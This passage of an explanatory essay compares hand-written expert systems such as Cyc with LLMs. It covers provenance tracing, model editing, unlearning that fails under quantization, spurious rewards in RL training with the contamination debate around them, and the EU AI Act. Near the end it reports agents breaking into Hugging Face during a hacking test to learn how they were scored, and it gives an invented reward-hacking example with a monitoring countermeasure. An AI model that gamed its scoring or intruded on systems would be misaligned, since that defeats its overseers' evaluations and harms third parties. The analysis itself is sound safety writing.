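Cyc shows how far people can get by writing the knowledge down instead. Lenat and Marcus report that people took four decades and 2,000 person-years to enter tens of millions of statements and rules, and that a person checked each one. Most are true only by default. For instance, teachers usually work sitting down, but gym teachers don't. Cyc therefore weighs arguments for and against an answer instead of presenting it as proven.

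Even so, a long chain of sensible steps can end in a false conclusion. Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step in such a chain holds 99% of the time, independently of the others, all of them hold only

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of the time. Hand-written knowledge doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though a person can at least read the steps and look for the bad one.

Lenat and Marcus place Cyc and LLMs at opposite ends of a range rather than treating them as the same approach. They concede that Cyc often lacks breadth and converses less well than a chatbot, and they want to combine the two. An early trial shows the difficulty of doing so. The Cyc team asked GPT-3 to translate into Cyc's formal language a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The translation looked almost right at first, but it had the date, rather than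 "you", touching the object.

### Inspecting and repairing the two kinds of system

For each answer, Cyc can list every step of its reasoning and the source of every fact it used. One of its tools also warns an editor when a new statement contradicts an old one. Maintaining an expert system still takes a lot of work, as XCON's maintainers learned, but the editor can see what she is changing. Dietterich points out that an LLM's facts are spread through its parameters, so developers cannot easily update a fact or tell which documents an answer came from. Researchers have made some progress on both problems.

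*OLMoTrace* (2025), by Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, describes a tool that finds passages in an LLM's answer that also occur word for word in the model's training data. It searches several trillion tokens in a few seconds. A match shows where the words appear but does not prove that the model learned the answer there. If a model pieces together a false claim from many documents, the tool may find no match. The tool also needs the full training data, which few commercial developers publish.

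A model can instead search for documents and cite them. Dietterich reports a 2023 evaluation of four AI search services, in which the documents did not fully support 48.5% of the generated sentences, and 25.5% of the cited documents were irrelevant. Readers can check these citations, but unlike Cyc's list of steps, they do not record how the model reached its answer.

Researchers have developed editing methods that change a single fact in a model by altering a small part of its parameters. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues tested these methods under more realistic conditions and found that they succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. The results differed mainly because earlier tests fed the model the correct words of the new answer as it generated each one, so a mistake in the first word could not affect the rest. When the group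 made edits one after another, the methods failed badly by the thousandth edit. By contrast, DEC's programmers changed about 3,000 of XCON's rules every year and still had a satisfactory program.

Unlearning, the removal of what a model has learned, has proved equally fragile. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined methods designed to remove chosen material without harming the model's other abilities. The treated models retained 21% of the material on average. When the group stored each parameter in only four bits, a common way to save memory, that figure rose to 83%.

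The likely cause is rounding. Four bits allow only 16 values. Suppose these values lie 0.05 apart, and unlearning moves a parameter from 0.34 to 0.36. Both numbers round to 0.35, so compression erases the change. Unlearning had never really removed the material, and a test of the uncompressed model would have missed most of it.

Developers can get a more durable result by leaving the material out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. Filtering is more like never writing a rule than deleting one, because developers have to know what to exclude before training begins. Later editing and unlearning methods may do better, but no repair in these studies was as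 simple and certain as changing the mistyped 4% to 40%.

### Coin tosses as rewards

Rewards are another input that expert systems do not have. To improve an LLM's mathematics, developers often have it write several answers to each problem and reward the correct ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced these rewards with worse ones, including a coin toss that ignored the answer. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics. Before the training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

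| What the program rewarded | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that matched a known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Answers at random, half the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though a coin toss contains no information about mathematics. The same random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

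Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a habit Qwen already had. In 65% of its answers, it wrote out a short computer program as part of its reasoning, although it could not run it. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others only 28%. After training with random rewards, 95.6% of its answers included a program. If the accuracy of each type of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the score to about 59.5%, nearly half of the gain. The group also brought out the habit without any training by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", and the score rose to 64.4%.

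Random rewards favour what the model already does most often because the training method limits how far a token's probability can move in one round. Without that limit, random rewards should push a habit down as often as up, since the method compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Suppose the limit is 20% of the old value in either direction. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach the upper limit of 108%, but the lower limit of 72% can stop it from falling further. The limit restrains only the downward pushes, so on balance the token's probability rises. A token with a probability of 2% can reach both limits, at 2.4% and 1.6%, so it has no such advantage. When the researchers removed the limit, the score rose or fell by chance.

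### Had the model seen the test?

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues for a less flattering explanation, that the test problems were already in Qwen's training data. It reproduced both the gain in Qwen and the poor results in Llama. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, gives the main evidence. When given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. On a new set of problems that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

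The original experiment gives a similar reason for caution. On problems from a 2025 competition, written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards clearly outperformed the others, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The starting score may also have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen's official prompt format made the untrained model perform much worse, so some of the improvement may only have been recovery from a bad prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the same concern about several similar studies. They argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no extra training.

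Leaked test problems may not fully explain the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) says that its training problems are not among the sources listed for Qwen, though this does not show whether the test problems were. According to *Checking the Checkers*, another study found gains in models other than Qwen and concluded that the probability limit had too small an effect to explain them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of problems. The result depended heavily on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen and Llama showed the same pattern. This suggests that the instruction brings out an ability the model already has, and that random rewards sometimes reinforce it.

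*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and limits. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues caution that large gains in Qwen do not necessarily reflect an improvement in ability.

### Can the principle be false?

Most people would call a coin toss garbage as a measure of mathematical skill, so on the strong reading of GIGO, the training should have done no good. Instead, Qwen's score rose by 21.4 points. If Qwen had memorised some of the problems, it may not have improved at mathematics, but the strong reading predicts that it would get worse, and it did not.

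A defender could reply that the useful input came from pretraining. This is almost certainly true, and the weak reading requires it. But the weak reading is a theorem, so no experiment could refute it. The strong reading can be refuted only if someone says beforehand which input is flawed and what harm it should do. By that standard, the strong reading has had some successes. For example, anyone who knew that labellers had marked most 3s as 8s could have predicted what the model would learn, although the strong reading failed with the coin toss.

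If a defender of "garbage in, garbage out" decides whether the input was good or bad only after seeing the result, the principle becomes untestable, as with the pneumonia records. Used this way, it also cannot explain why models respond differently to the same input. Qwen and Llama were trained with the same random rewards, but only Qwen improved. The cause must be a difference between the models, such as their behavior after pretraining, which the principle does not identify.

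Scoring rules make the word even harder to apply. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents' main goal seemed to be to understand how their test was scored.

A scoring rule can reinforce behavior its developers didn't intend even if every score is accurate. In an invented example, which is not a reconstruction of that incident, a rule awards one point for each correct solution and never makes a mistake. A model averages 0.3 points per task when it works as its developers intended, and 0.6 when it first finds out how the scoring program works. Training on this rule makes the second method more common.

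Every practical scoring rule leaves something out, and usually nobody minds until a model exploits the omission. Developers can still call this rule garbage because it ignores how the model earns its points, but from that they learn only that they dislike the result. Wiener's warning is more useful because it directs them to the difference between what they rewarded and what they wanted. In the example, they could monitor the model's methods and give no points for interfering with the scoring. If the monitor caught half of these attempts, the second method would earn 0.3 points on average and lose its advantage.

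MYCIN and XCON have no close counterpart to this fault. Their builders judged them by their results, but a person had to change the rules, because the programs did not adjust themselves to score better.

### How European law classifies them

The European Union had to decide, for practical purposes, whether to treat expert systems and learned systems as the same kind of thing. Its AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system, in essence, as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act's introductory text allows this inference to rest on machine learning or on knowledge that people have encoded, but excludes programs that only carry out operations under rules that people alone have defined.

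Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, that exclusion does not cover expert systems, even though people write their rules. The guidelines give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI, because such programs draw conclusions about a patient from encoded medical knowledge. MYCIN would therefore probably count as an AI system, but Robodebt's averaging probably would not, since it was a fixed calculation.

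The definition can include hand-written systems and exclude some learned ones. The guidelines also exclude some established uses of simple statistical methods, including logistic regression, on the ground that they do not go beyond basic data processing. The bank's simplest learned model could fall outside the definition, depending on how the bank used it, while a loan adviser built like MYCIN fell inside.

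The Act does treat the two kinds of system differently in its rules on data. Developers of high-risk systems that learn from data must use training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. If a high-risk system involves no training, these requirements apply only to the data used to test it. Developers of LLMs that can serve many purposes must follow further rules, including one that requires them to publish a summary of the training content.

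The phrase about the intended purpose would matter for data like the pneumonia records, which lacked some of the information needed to decide which patients to send home.
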